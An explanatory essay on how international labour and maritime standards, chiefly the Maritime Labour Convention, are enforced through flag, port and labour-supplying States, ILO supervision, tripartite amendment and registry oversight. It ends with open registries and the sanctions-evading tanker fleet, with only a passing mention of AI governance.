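# Enforcing international standards through inspection and certification: labour and maritime rules, and what they suggest for AI

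## Who makes and who enforces the rules for work at sea

International labour standards are rules about working conditions that governments agree on and then apply at home. They cover matters such as the minimum age for work, hours of rest, wages, food and medical care. Governments enforce them largely through inspections and certificates. In an inspection, an official, or someone acting for one, visits the workplace and checks whether it meets the rules. A certificate records the result so that the next official does not have to repeat the whole inspection. Merchant shipping relies heavily on both, and some proposals for international rules on AI borrow from how it uses them.

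Shipping is a large industry and hard to oversee from any one place. The International Chamber of Shipping (2026), the shipowners' trade body, counts more than 2.5 million seafarers on up to 74,000 vessels. A ship may belong to a company in one country, fly the flag of a second and hire its crew in a third. It spends most of its time where no inspector can reach it, whereas a factory stands in one country, whose inspectors can visit it on any working day.

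### From a treaty to a shipowner

A treaty binds States. A shipping company is not a party to it and cannot legally breach it, so the treaty's rules must become national law before they bind the company. First, a conference adopts the text, which at that point binds nobody. Then a government ratifies the treaty, formally accepting it as binding on its country. Finally, the country writes the content into its own law, and only that law, with its own penalties, binds the shipowner. IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same sequence for the International Maritime Organization's treaties, explaining that a State needs national legislation before it can apply them to ships under its flag or inspect foreign ships properly. The same treaty rule can therefore apply to two ships in different wording, and a badly drafted statute or an understaffed inspectorate can prevent it from being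 applied to a ship at all.

Two United Nations agencies host most of the rule-making. The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets labour standards for all kinds of work and has dealt with seafarers for over a century. Its treaties cover matters such as seafarers' employment contracts and cabins. It has 187 member States, and employers' and workers' organisations take part alongside governments. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which first met in 1959 and now has 176 members, handles the safety and security of shipping and pollution from ships. Its treaties cover matters such as lifeboats and officers' training.

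The ILO and the IMO check States rather than sending inspectors aboard ships. Governments report to the ILO on how they apply the Conventions they have ratified, and a Committee of Experts reviews that application. The IMO audits its member States. In August 2026 it announced the end of its first full audit cycle, having audited 168 States since the scheme became mandatory in 2016 (IMO, 2026).

The flag State, where a ship is registered, is the first to be responsible for enforcing the rules on board. Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires every State to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships flying its flag in administrative, technical and social matters. The State must keep a register of ships and apply its own law to each ship's master, officers and crew. It must also take the measures needed for safety at sea, including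 those on manning, labour conditions and crew training. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at suitable intervals afterwards. In all of this, the State must conform to "generally accepted international regulations", which are detailed in other treaties, chiefly those made at the IMO and the ILO.

Article 94 has much less detail on what happens when a flag State neglects these duties. Another State with clear grounds to suspect neglect may report the facts to the flag State, which must then investigate and, "if appropriate", fix the problem. The article gives the complaining State no further step, so the procedure ends if the flag State investigates and decides that nothing is wrong. This weakness matters because owners can often choose their flag, and it is one reason States also inspect foreign ships in their own ports.

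### The Maritime Labour Convention

The main text on seafarers' working and living conditions is the ILO's *2006 Maritime Labour Convention* (MLC), which replaced many older treaties. Article X lists the 36 Conventions and one Protocol that it revises, which date from 1920 to 1996 and cover subjects as narrow as the certification of ships' cooks. Seafarers' Rights International, a legal research centre, puts the total at 68 because it also counts the ILO's non-binding Recommendations. The *International Labour Office contribution to the report of the Secretary-General on Oceans* (2025) explains that the ILO merged the older standards because they had fallen behind conditions on board, had too few ratifications, or had weak means of enforcement.

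There was also an economic reason. According to Seafarers' Rights International, shipowners facing low freight rates and rising costs in the late twentieth century moved ships to foreign registers that offered tax incentives and looser crewing rules. Some ships went to States that had neither seafarers of their own nor a working system of labour law. Owners who kept to decent standards then had to compete with owners who did not. In 2001 shipowners' and seafarers' delegates at the ILO jointly asked for global standards covering the whole industry. After five years of drafting, the ILO's conference adopted the MLC on 23 February 2006.

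The treaty was to take effect twelve months after ratification by at least 30 ILO members together holding at least 33 per cent of the world's gross tonnage. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, not its weight.) Under this double condition, neither thirty States with hardly any ships nor three or four giant registers could bring the treaty into force on their own. The tonnage condition was the easier one to meet. The thirtieth ratification arrived on 20 August 2012, six and a half years after adoption, as Maritime Professional's *Milestone Ratifications of Seafarers' Labor Rights Charter* (2012) reported, and by then the ratifying States held nearly 60 per cent of the world's tonnage. The first thirty, listed in Seafarers' Rights International's *When does the MLC apply*, included the large registers of Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas, as well as Switzerland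 and Luxembourg, which have no coast. The MLC entered into force on 20 August 2013.

By May 2026, 112 States had ratified the Maritime Labour Convention, covering more than 96 per cent of world tonnage, according to the Greek shipping magazine Naftika Chronika. Four years earlier, 98 States had ratified it, covering 91 per cent. The Convention still binds each new State only a year after ratification. The Dutch government's treaty record, *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006*, shows that the Solomon Islands ratified on 8 January 2026 and will be bound from 8 January 2027.

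The tonnage figure is high, but it reflects only where ships are registered. About 75 ILO members have not ratified the treaty, and a country with few registered ships may still run busy ports or supply many seafarers. On the treaty's twentieth anniversary, the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List (2026) listed "major non-ratifying states" and uneven enforcement among the treaty's persistent problems. There is a fair argument that rules accepted for 96 per cent of the fleet have become "generally accepted" in the sense of Article 94, so that some of them would also apply to ships under the remaining flags, but the article's wording does not settle this.

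The MLC has broad coverage within the ratifying States. It defines a seafarer as anyone who works on board in any capacity, including a waiter on a cruise ship. It applies to publicly and privately owned ships in ordinary commercial use, but excludes warships, traditional vessels such as dhows and junks, ships that stay in inland or sheltered waters, and fishing vessels. Fishers have a separate ILO treaty from 2007, which had 24 ratifications by June 2025, compared with 110 for the MLC.

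### Firm rules, flexible details

The MLC consists of Articles, Regulations and a Code, and whether a provision is binding depends on where it appears. The Articles contain the general obligations, definitions and procedure. The Regulations state the basic rights and duties on each subject, and the Code gives the details. Part A of the Code contains mandatory Standards, and Part B contains non-mandatory Guidelines. The Regulations and Code share one numbering system under five Titles. The first four cover entry to the work, employment conditions, accommodation and food, and health and social protection, and Title 5 covers enforcement. For example, Regulation 1.1 sets the minimum age for work on a ship at 16. Standard A1.1 also bans night work for anyone under 18, with limited exceptions for training. Guideline B1.1 advises governments to give special attention to the needs of young people.

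Social security shows how A and B differ in practice. Standard A4.5 lists nine branches of social security and obliges a State to provide at least three of them when it ratifies. Guideline B4.5 recommends that these include medical care, sickness benefit and employment injury benefit. Pakistan named exactly those three. Syria, according to the Dutch government record, named old-age, employment injury, invalidity and survivors' benefit. Syria's list satisfies the Standard but departs from the Guideline by omitting medical care and sickness benefit, which the treaty permits.

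Part B is not mandatory, but Article VI requires a State to give it "due consideration". An explanatory note published with the text gives the example of the medicine chest, which Part A requires every ship to carry. Part B explains how to store, use and maintain the contents. Governments may use another method as long as the chest is in fact properly kept, but those that follow Part B can be sure that the ILO's supervisors will accept their arrangements. Inspectors in foreign ports may check a ship only against the mandatory layers.

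Even Part A is somewhat flexible. Article VI allows a State that is "not in a position" to implement a Standard as written to use measures that are "substantially equivalent". A country might, for example, use a collective agreement where the Standard calls for legislation. The measure must help to achieve in full the general object and purpose of the provision, and it must give effect to the provision itself.

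A measure counts as equivalent if the State "satisfies itself" that both conditions hold, so the State that wants the exception is also the first judge of it. Seafarers' Rights International insists that this does not give States unlimited discretion, and there are some real limits. The State has to record each equivalent measure in a declaration that certified ships carry, where foreign inspectors and the crew can read it. The option also does not extend to the Standards in Title 5, so a government may adapt the rule on cabins but may not substitute its own version of the inspection system. The ILO defends the arrangement on the grounds that a rigid treaty would never have attracted wide ratification, which is plausible given how few States had ratified many of the older Conventions.

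### One ship and four States

The *Marit*, an invented bulk carrier of 30,000 gross tons, is registered in Liberia. A company in Norway owns it, an agency in Manila recruited its crew, and it is sailing to Rotterdam. Liberia, Norway, the Philippines and the Netherlands were all among the first thirty States bound by the MLC.

Liberia, as the flag State, has the most duties. It must have laws that implement the treaty, inspect the *Marit* regularly, and ensure the ship carries a certificate showing that its working and living conditions passed inspection. It must investigate any complaint that is not plainly baseless, and hold an official inquiry after a serious accident that injures or kills someone. It may authorise a private organisation to inspect and certify the ship on its behalf, but it remains fully responsible for the result.

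Liberian law, following the MLC, requires the shipowner to provide each seafarer with a signed employment agreement, wages, food, medical care and travel home. If the Norwegian company hands the running of the ship to a management firm in Singapore, and that firm agrees to take on the owner's duties under the MLC, the firm counts as the shipowner under the MLC. Seafarers therefore don't have to search through several companies to find the one responsible.

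The Philippines is the labour-supplying State, and its duties begin before seafarers board the ship. Private recruitment agencies may operate there only under a licence or a similar form of regulation. The State must forbid them to keep blacklists that shut qualified seafarers out of work or to charge seafarers for a job. Seafarers pay only for a medical certificate, the national seafarer's book and a passport or similar travel document, while the shipowner pays for visas. Agencies must explain the contract before the seafarer signs, check that it complies with the law, and make sure, as far as practicable, that the shipowner can afford to keep the crew from being stranded abroad. They must also hold insurance, or something equivalent, to compensate seafarers for money lost when the agency or the shipowner doesn't meet its obligations to them. The Philippine authorities must inspect the agencies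 and prosecute breaches. The State must also provide seafarers who ordinarily live there with social security no worse than that of workers ashore.

This duty falls on the country where the agency is based because Liberian inspectors could hardly check what happens in a Manila office months before a voyage. If the agency had been in a country outside the MLC, Liberia would have had to require the shipowner to ensure, as far as practicable, that the agency met the same standard. That safeguard is weaker because it relies on a customer to police its supplier.

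The Netherlands, as port State, may send an officer aboard the *Marit* in Rotterdam. The officer normally starts with the ship's papers, can look further if there is reason to, and in serious cases must keep the ship from sailing. The Netherlands must also let the crew make complaints ashore, and it may not treat a ship from a non-ratifying State more favourably than the *Marit*.

Now suppose the Norwegian company stops paying wages. A sailor can complain to the Dutch officer, who must investigate and, if the dispute stays unresolved, ask Liberia for a corrective plan. Liberia must act against the shipowner under its own law. The Manila agency's insurance should cover losses, and since 2017 an amendment to the MLC has required ships to carry proof of financial security for abandoned crews. Norway has no duty to inspect the ship just because the owner is there, because Title 5 divides enforcement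 among flag, port and labour-supplying States. The MLC expressly leaves other law to determine whether a Norwegian court would hear the sailor's claim.

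## Rules made by governments, employers and unions together

The companies and crews covered by the MLC also had votes when the ILO adopted it. Under this arrangement, which the ILO calls tripartism, governments, employers' organisations and workers' organisations make decisions together, each with its own votes. The ILO's Constitution has every member State send four delegates to the annual International Labour Conference: two for the government, one for the country's employers and one for its workers. Delegates vote as individuals, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government. A new Convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, which governments cannot normally reach alone because they hold only half the votes.

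Consultation is a weaker right. Under Article II of the MLC, if it is unclear whether a group of people on board counts as seafarers, the national authority decides "after consultation with" the shipowners' and seafarers' organisations. The authority has to hear them but may decide against both. Similarly, only governments vote at the IMO. Bodies such as the International Chamber of Shipping and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), the global federation of transport unions, attend as observers who can speak and submit papers.

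### Amending the Convention

The MLC has its own standing body, the Special Tripartite Committee, which reviews how the treaty works and votes on changes to it. Under Article XIII of the treaty, each ratifying government sends two representatives, and the ILO's Governing Body, its executive, appoints the shipowner and seafarer representatives. Governments that have not ratified may take part but not vote. Votes are weighted so that the shipowners' and seafarers' groups each have half the voting power of the governments present.

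If 80 ratifying governments attend and each counts as one vote, shipowners have 40 votes and seafarers have 40, out of a total of 160. An amendment needs 107 votes, which is two-thirds of the total, and at least half the voting power of each group: 40 from governments, 20 from shipowners and 20 from seafarers. If every government and shipowner votes in favour, the amendment has 120 votes but still fails if fewer than 20 come from seafarers. The same coalition would win in the full Conference, so shipowners and seafarers each have a veto in the Committee that they lack in the Conference.

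In return, amendments can take effect quickly. The Committee's procedure, set out in Article XV, covers only the detailed Code. It runs as follows:

1. The shipowners' group, the seafarers' group or a government proposes a change. A government needs the backing of one of the two groups or of at least five ratifying governments.
2. The ILO's Director-General sends the proposal to all member States, which normally have six months to comment.
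3. The Committee votes, provided at least half of the ratifying governments are there.
4. The next Conference approves the amendment by two-thirds of the votes cast, or sends it back.
5. The ratifying States have a period, normally two years, in which to object. The amendment fails only if more than 40 per cent of them object and the objectors hold at least 40 per cent of the ratifying States' tonnage.
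6. Six months after that period ends, the amendment takes effect.

Lawyers call the fifth step tacit acceptance, because silence counts as consent. With 112 ratifications, at least 45 States would have to object to block a change. Tacit acceptance does not apply to changes to the Articles and Regulations, which go through the full Conference and bind only the States that then ratify them.

A single State can still stay out. Before the objection period ends, it may give notice that an amendment will bind it only once it expressly accepts, or it may postpone the amendment's effect, usually by up to a year. If it takes the first option, States that have accepted the amendment need not recognise its certificates on the matters the amendment covers. A State that only postpones keeps that recognition.

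### The 2025 package

In March 2025, *Maritime Labour Convention amendments* (Boyle, 2025) described the 16 proposals then before the Committee. Governments had made five, seafarers five and shipowners one, and seafarers and shipowners had made the other five jointly. Boyle, legal director of the officers' union Nautilus, wrote that workers' representatives wanted recognition of seafarers as key workers, a stronger right to go ashore, more hours of rest, free training on new technology, and action on harassment and on the prosecution of seafarers after accidents.

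The Committee met in Geneva from 7 to 11 April and adopted a package by consensus. Governments must recognise seafarers as key workers and make it easier for them to travel to and from their ships. Seafarers may go ashore without a visa or special permit, whatever flag the ship flies, and an authority that refuses must give its reasons in writing if asked. Flag States must see that shipowners have policies against violence and harassment. The new text specifies which repatriation costs the owner pays, including 30 kilograms of baggage, according to IHRB's *Will new amendments to the 2025 Maritime Labour Convention advance seafarer rights?* (2025). West P&I's *Amendments to the Maritime Labour Convention*, a summary by a marine insurer, reports that the rules on complaints strengthen protection against retaliation but also protect against malicious complaints, a sign of some bargaining.

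The shipowners were content. BIMCO's *Maritime Labour Convention* (2025), a notice from a shipping association that sat with the shipowners' group, particularly praised key-worker status and shore leave. This is understandable because both mainly place duties on governments, and shipowners also lose money when they cannot get a crew home.

The Committee adopted no new limits on hours of rest, however, and instead passed a resolution calling for a joint working group with the IMO, which has its own rules on the subject, according to *International agreements on working conditions at sea* (2025) by KVNR, the Dutch shipowners' association. More rest probably means larger crews or slower port calls, and shipowners would bear most of that cost. Simbulan's *ILC adopts amendments to the MLC, 2006* reports that the seafarers' group welcomed the package but said that work and rest hours and the maximum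 time on board still needed attention. Ten months later, Europe's transport unions were still asking for shorter hours in ETF's statement *20 years of the maritime labour convention MLC 2006* (2026). If the Committee adopted a limit at its next meeting, in April 2028, the limit would take effect at the end of 2030 on the usual timetable.

The Conference approved the 2025 package on 6 June. States can object until 23 June 2027, and the amendments should take effect on 23 December 2027, about 32 months after the Committee's vote. The MLC itself took seven and a half years from adoption to entry into force.

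Tacit acceptance, however, covers only States that had ratified the treaty before the Conference approved the amendment. China ratified in 2015, after the Conference had approved the 2014 amendments on financial security for abandoned crews but before they took effect. Arnette (2026), in *20 Years of the Maritime Labour Convention*, a report for the Nautilus Federation of maritime unions, still lists China among the States that have not accepted them. France and the Netherlands opted out of tacit acceptance for the 2018 amendments, which keep wages running while pirates hold a seafarer captive, by giving notice that these would bind them only after express acceptance. Arnette concedes that most disagreements so far have been minor or procedural but expects more once amendments touch rest hours, and wants a full Conference to merge the treaty and its amendments into one text again.

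### Who checks the governments

Article 22 of the ILO Constitution requires governments to report to the ILO, in practice every three years on the most important Conventions and every six on most others. The Committee of Experts, which has twenty independent members, reads the reports along with any comments from unions and employers. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the Committee makes a "direct request" about technical points or missing information and publishes an "observation" about serious problems. A committee of government, employer and worker delegates at the Conference then picks some of the observations, usually about two dozen a year, and questions the governments concerned in public.

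Two procedures start with an accusation rather than a routine report. Under Article 24, an employers' or workers' organisation can file a "representation" that a State is not applying a Convention it has ratified. Under Article 26, a State can file a "complaint" against another if both have ratified the Convention, and delegates to the Conference can also file one. The Governing Body may then appoint a Commission of Inquiry. The accused government can accept the Commission's recommendations or take the case to the International Court of Justice. If the government does not carry out the recommendations, Article 33 allows the Governing Body to recommend to the Conference whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient".

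The Conference has used Article 33 only three times in more than a century. In 2000 it asked governments, employers and workers to review their dealings with Myanmar so that these did not support forced labour there. It lifted the measures in 2012 and 2013, after Myanmar's government had begun to co-operate, but Western sanctions were also putting pressure on the government, and nobody can separate the two effects. In 2023 the Conference used Article 33 against Belarus for suppressing independent unions, 19 years after a Commission of Inquiry had reported. In 2025 it used it against Myanmar again, over the conduct of the military government. *IndustriALL demands ILO cut funding to Myanmar junta over labour abuse* (Singsit, 2026) reported that IndustriALL, a global union federation, was still calling for tougher sanctions and an end to Myanmar's trade preferences a year later. Article 33 depends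 on governments to act, since each decides what to do about the Conference's recommendation.

The IMO, which some proposals for an international AI body take as a model, audits governments through its Member State Audit Scheme. A small team of auditors from other countries visits the national maritime administration and examines whether it has the laws, staff and records to carry out its duties as a flag, port and coastal State. The State responds to the findings with a corrective action plan. The scheme covers only the IMO's own treaties, so it leaves out the MLC.

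Passing an on-site audit is harder than submitting a written report, which can describe good laws that nobody applies. But the IMO publishes its findings mostly in summaries that do not name the State, and unions and shipowners have no formal part in the audit. The ILO names governments publicly and lets the people affected contradict them. Neither agency can fine a State or close its ship register.

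### The crew-change crisis

The system faced its hardest test in 2020, when governments closed their borders against Covid-19. Seafarers whose contracts had ended could not leave their ships, and their replacements could not board. The IMO estimated that about 400,000 people were stuck on board by the end of that year. Arnette describes crews working months beyond their contracts, with little access to medical care ashore.

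The MLC already dealt with this. Standard A2.5 entitles seafarers to go home after a period on board that must be shorter than twelve months, and obliges port States to facilitate their repatriation and replacement. But the governments that were supposed to enforce the rule were breaking it. An inspector can hold a ship whose owner keeps the crew on board too long, but that achieves little if the inspector's own government will not let the crew land. Some charterers, the companies that hire ships, were also at fault, because they wrote clauses into their contracts that forbade crew changes during the hire.

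In October 2020 the International Chamber of Shipping, representing shipowners, and the ITF, representing unions, both told the Committee of Experts that ratifying States had breached the MLC. The experts largely agreed. In December they wrote that a State could no longer plead force majeure, meaning events beyond its control, once it had some way to comply, even a cumbersome one. A committee of governments alone seems unlikely to have reached that view of themselves so soon.

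The finding did not get seafarers home. It carried no penalty, and so many States were at fault that few were in a position to file a complaint against another. By 2022 at least 65 States had designated seafarers as key workers, but they did so voluntarily and the crisis had eased by then. The duty to do so becomes binding only in December 2027. gCaptain's *Seafarers Officially Designated as Key Workers in Maritime Labour Convention Update* quotes Deirdre Fitzpatrick of Seafarers' Rights International calling it "a tribute to tripartism", which is a fair description of how the rule came about. It is much less certain that the rule would hold in another pandemic, because governments ignored the existing duty in 2020 even though it was clear enough.

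### The dispute over the right to strike

Employers and workers agreed during the crew-change crisis, but for more than thirty years they have disagreed about whether the ILO's Convention 87 of 1948, on freedom of association, protects the right to strike. The Convention does not mention strikes, but over several decades the Committee of Experts came to interpret it as protecting the right to strike, and stated this view fully in 1992. From 1989 the employers' representatives objected both to that interpretation and to the experts' authority to interpret the Convention at all.

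In 2012 the ILO's Conference committee examined no cases of non-compliance. The employers refused to discuss any that involved the right to strike, so the committee could not agree on which cases to take up. Governments accused of other violations therefore escaped its review that year as well. The committee later resumed its work but kept the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention 87.

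Negotiations failed, and in July 2023 the workers' group asked the Governing Body to refer the question to the International Court of Justice. Its spokesperson had already warned that the group could not wait much longer, according to the union confederation ITUC (2023). The employers instead wanted a protocol to the Convention, a supplementary treaty that the three groups would negotiate among themselves. On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body voted for referral by 33 to 21, with 2 abstentions (International Court of Justice, 2023). The next day it declined to add new rules on strikes to the agenda of the 2024 Conference.

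Some participants argued before the Court that an opinion would endanger dialogue between the groups, or that the Convention's drafting records deserved special weight because they showed what the three groups had agreed. The Court rejected both arguments. It noted that the ILO's members had tried for years to settle the matter and that the ILO's Constitution sends disputes over interpretation to the Court. It found the drafting records inconclusive.

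On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. It reasoned that strikes are among the "activities" that Article 3 lets workers' organisations organise, because they serve the purpose set out in Article 10, which is to further and defend workers' interests. The Court found further support in human rights treaties and gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, though it did not treat them as binding.

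The workers won on the question they had asked, but the employers' complaint was broader. The original request also asked whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find such a right and define its limits, but the workers' side dropped that question before the vote. The Court expressly left the scope and conditions of the right open, and its advisory opinion is not legally binding. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion. The Governing Body was due to consider its response in November 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion recognizes the right to strike*.

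### Whose voice counts

The best evidence for tripartism in shipping is the vote on the MLC, which delegates adopted by 314 votes to none, with two abstentions. Wide ratification followed. Owners and crews also know things that labour ministries don't, such as what happens when a ship has six hours in port and the agent cannot get anyone a visa. But the same tripartite Conference produced the older maritime Conventions, which were often poorly ratified, so joint rule-making is evidently not enough to secure wide acceptance.

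Because of the veto, the Committee moves fastest when shipowners and seafarers want the same thing from governments, and it can postpone questions that divide them, such as hours of rest, for years. Delay may still be better than a rule that shipowners voted against and flag States then declined to apply, but seafarers could reasonably disagree, since they work an average of 75 hours a week according to a World Maritime University survey that Arnette cites.

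Some of the people these rules affect have no seat in the negotiations. Governments choose worker delegates in agreement with the most representative unions, but most of the world's workers belong to no union, and more than half work informally. A proposed ILO Convention for people who find work through digital platforms reached the Conference's agenda only in 2025, well over a decade after such platforms became common. IndustriALL's *ILO Platform Workers Convention 2026 Explained* (2026) presents the result. At sea, the ITF coordinates the seafarers' group and the International Chamber of Shipping the shipowners' group, as Cyprus Mail's *Global shipping community reaffirms support for seafarers* (2025) notes. There is no group for charterers, although their contracts helped to keep crews on board in 2020, or for people still looking for a first job on a ship. In a 2024 survey co-run by IHRB,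 31 per cent of seafarers said that someone had asked them to pay a recruitment fee, which the MLC forbids, and the 2025 package did little about such fees.

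## The flag State's duty and the owner's choice of flag

The flag State is the first to enforce on board what governments, shipowners and unions agree in Geneva, and shipowners can usually choose the flag State. An owner applies to a registry, pays its fees, and can take the ship elsewhere if the registry becomes too demanding. The company therefore selects and pays the authority that has the first duty to control it. A ship can keep the same hull, crew and route when it changes flag, whereas a factory owner who moves to get away from the local labour inspectors has to leave the building behind and hire new workers.

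The practice is about a century old. In the 1920s, American owners put passenger ships under Panama's flag so they could keep serving alcohol during Prohibition, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI.

### One State in charge

On the high seas, which belong to no country, normally only the flag State may enforce the law on a ship. Lawyers call this exclusive flag State jurisdiction. It lets ships sail without interference from foreign navies and makes one State answerable for each ship, which is also why a ship may fly only one flag at a time.

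Barnes (2015), in *Flag States*, sets out the exceptions. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship that it suspects of piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting or having no nationality. When a ship has broken a coastal State's laws, that State may chase it from its own waters onto the high seas. The flag State may also agree to a boarding. Bad working conditions are not an exception, so a Dutch patrol that met the *Marit* in mid-Atlantic would need Liberia's consent to board and check the crew's wages, although the Netherlands has its own authority when the ship is in Rotterdam.

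Article 91 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each State set its own conditions for registering ships. It also requires a "genuine link" between the State and the ship, but does not define the link or set any consequence if it is missing. Older maritime nations tended to require local owners or crews. According to Barnes, the drafters of an earlier treaty, in 1958, considered letting other States refuse to recognise a ship's nationality if the link was missing, but dropped the idea because it cut into State sovereignty and developing countries opposed it. A 1986 United Nations treaty was meant to fill the gap with conditions on ownership, crewing and management, but its terms were so loose that they would hardly have constrained anyone, and it never entered into force.

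### The *Saiga* case

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had to decide what purpose the genuine link serves in *M/V Saiga (No 2)*. The *Saiga*, a small tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. On 28 October 1997, a day after the *Saiga* had refuelled three fishing boats, a Guinean patrol boat fired on it and arrested it beyond the southern limit of Guinea's economic zone. Two people on board suffered severe injuries. Guinea unloaded the cargo, and its courts convicted the master of smuggling and tax evasion.

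When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality because there was no genuine link between the *Saiga* and Saint Vincent. According to ITLOS's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999), the Tribunal answered that the genuine-link requirement exists to make flag States carry out their duties more effectively, and does not give other States a test for challenging a registration. The Tribunal added that Guinea had not proved the link was missing. It also held that Guinea had arrested the ship unlawfully and used excessive force.

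The Tribunal's response to Guinea's second objection shows that a ship can keep its nationality despite a gap in its paperwork. The ship's provisional certificate had expired in September 1997, and Saint Vincent issued the permanent one a month after the arrest. The Tribunal still accepted the ship as Vincentian, partly because Saint Vincent had consistently acted as its flag State and partly because Guinea had raised the point so late.

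The judgment protects small States, and the shipowners who register with them, from foreign coastguards that doubt a ship's link to its flag State. But a State that suspects a flag State of neglecting its duties is left with the weak reporting procedure in Article 94. Barnes notes that a flag State may still be responsible under general international law for failing to control its ships, but no tribunal has allowed another State to disregard a flag for lack of a genuine link.

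### Do open registries lower standards?

Open registries now dominate the industry. At the start of 2026 the world fleet had a capacity of 2.5 billion deadweight tons, a measure of the weight ships can carry. Liberia had 447 million of these, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*, so these three open registries held about 45 per cent. The combined share of all open registries depends on which registers count as open. ISL's *SSMR Vol. 08*, a market review from a German shipping institute, puts the ten largest at 55 per cent, while Lloyd's List's *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states* puts all open registries at around three-quarters. Greek companies own more tonnage than those of any other country, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag.

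The ITF has campaigned against what it calls flags of convenience since 1948. The case against them runs roughly like this:

1. Owners can choose among many flags and switch quickly.
2. A registry earns fees from each ship it attracts, while inspecting ships costs it money.
3. Owners tend to choose the flag that costs them least, so a strict registry loses ships to a lenient one.
4. Other States can't make up for a lenient flag State.
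5. Registries therefore compete by being lenient, and standards fall.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The US Federal Maritime Commission, which announced an investigation of flag States, relied on the second when it warned that countries may compete for fees while keeping down the cost of inspections. Lloyd's List quotes the warning and agrees with it, although it has always defended owners' freedom to choose a flag. David Heindel of the ITF goes further in an article quoted by Chambers in *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*. He argues that the ambiguity over who controls a ship "is built into the business model", with owners profiting from opacity and the worst flag States from leniency.

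The third premise is much weaker. The largest registries are not the worst, as we would expect if owners simply wanted the most lenient flag. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers, the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama, each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria. The table comes from the shipowners' trade body, but its criteria include detentions by foreign inspectors, which owners do not control. ISL found that Liberia's tonnage grew by 6.1 per cent in a year and Malta's by 7.6 per cent. Owners evidently value something besides leniency. A ship under a badly ranked flag can expect more inspections in port, and delays are expensive, so the fourth premise holds at sea but much less in port.

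A registry also doesn't need a large country behind it. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have few resources, and private companies run their registries from offices in shipping centres. These companies hire classification societies to survey ships and can remove ships that fail from the register. This is probably enough to keep lifeboats and engines in order. It does less to address the unions' original complaint, which was partly about owners escaping the wages and labour laws of their own countries. A flag whose ships are rarely detained can still let owners avoid those wages and laws.

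The argument is strongest for the small registries at the other end of the market. Lloyd's List ranked flags by how many crews shipowners had abandoned without pay or a way home. The worst were Tanzania, Cameroon, Comoros, Palau, and St Kitts and Nevis, and four of the five are bound by the MLC's rule on financial security for abandoned crews. The IMO's Legal Committee heard of 310 new abandonment cases in 2025, according to BIMCO's *IMO LEG 114* (2026).

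### Unable or unwilling

The Marshall Islands has largely shown that a small, distant State can control foreign-owned ships, which critics of open registries had questioned for decades. Some international lawyers now argue that it matters more whether the State is willing to control them, because a registry that knowingly accepts unsafe ships will not improve with more staff or training.

The distinction is useful because the two failings need different remedies. A government that lacks inspectors can hire a competent firm or accept help from other States. A government that has decided not to inspect needs to be pressured, or to lose some of its privileges as a flag State. But unwillingness is harder to observe than a shortage of inspectors, and many registries that perform badly are probably just careless. The tankers that carry sanctioned oil offer the best test of willingness, because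 their owners want a registry that asks no questions, and other governments have told the registries involved exactly what they are registering.

### The tankers that evade sanctions

The "shadow fleet" carries oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela in defiance of Western sanctions. It consists mostly of ageing tankers with hidden owners, and it grew quickly after the G7 countries capped the price of Russian crude at the end of 2022. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* reports that the data firm Windward counted more than 2,100 vessels in early 2026. Other estimates are as low as about 600 tankers, because analysts define the fleet differently.

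Western sanctions do not bind Gabon or Cameroon, so neither State breaks the law of the sea just by ignoring them. A flag State's duties under Article 94 concern the condition of the ship and the treatment of the crew. Those duties are still relevant here, because many of these tankers are old, switch off their tracking signals and carry doubtful insurance.

When a registry does act, the owner moves the ship to another flag. Liberia struck off tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, and Gabon quickly registered them. Gabon had handed its registry to Intershipping Services, a private company in the United Arab Emirates, and by 2024 the registry was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. Britain and the EU sanctioned Intershipping Services in July 2025. RUSI counts eight other small registries that have offered flags to the fleet, including those of Comoros and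 landlocked Mongolia.

Panama, by contrast, has struck more than 650 vessels off its register since 2019, and when the US Treasury sanctioned three Panamanian ships on 8 October 2026, the authorities restricted them and began cancelling their registration within days, according to Newsroom Panama's *Panama Deregisters Three US-Sanctioned Tankers* (2026). Panama's tonnage fell by 3.9 per cent in the same year that Liberia's and Malta's grew. Panama may have lost some business by being strict, though the ISL review does not explain the fall.

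Gabon looks like the clearest case of unwillingness, since its register is unlikely to have become the world's fastest-growing by accident. Comoros, which had attracted the same kind of ship, took the work back from private operators and had the government issue all certificates. Cameroon is harder to place. allAfrica's *Can Cameroon Rescue Its Flag from 'Shadow Fleet'?* (2026) reports that the country began striking ships off its register under EU pressure, after about 100 vessels under its flag had been linked to the Russian fleet since December 2025. The article summarises an analysis by the researcher Raoul Sumo Tayo, who doubts that registry reform alone will stop the networks behind these ships.

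Some flag States earn little from their registries, which also makes it harder to accuse them of bad faith. The Cook Islands registered around 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade in 2024, yet expected only about 66,000 New Zealand dollars a year from its registry. Private operators often keep most of the income, and a foreign ministry may know little about what a contractor does in the country's name. The State is still legally responsible, but calling it unwilling may imply a deliberate policy that it doesn't have.

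### Flags with no registration behind them

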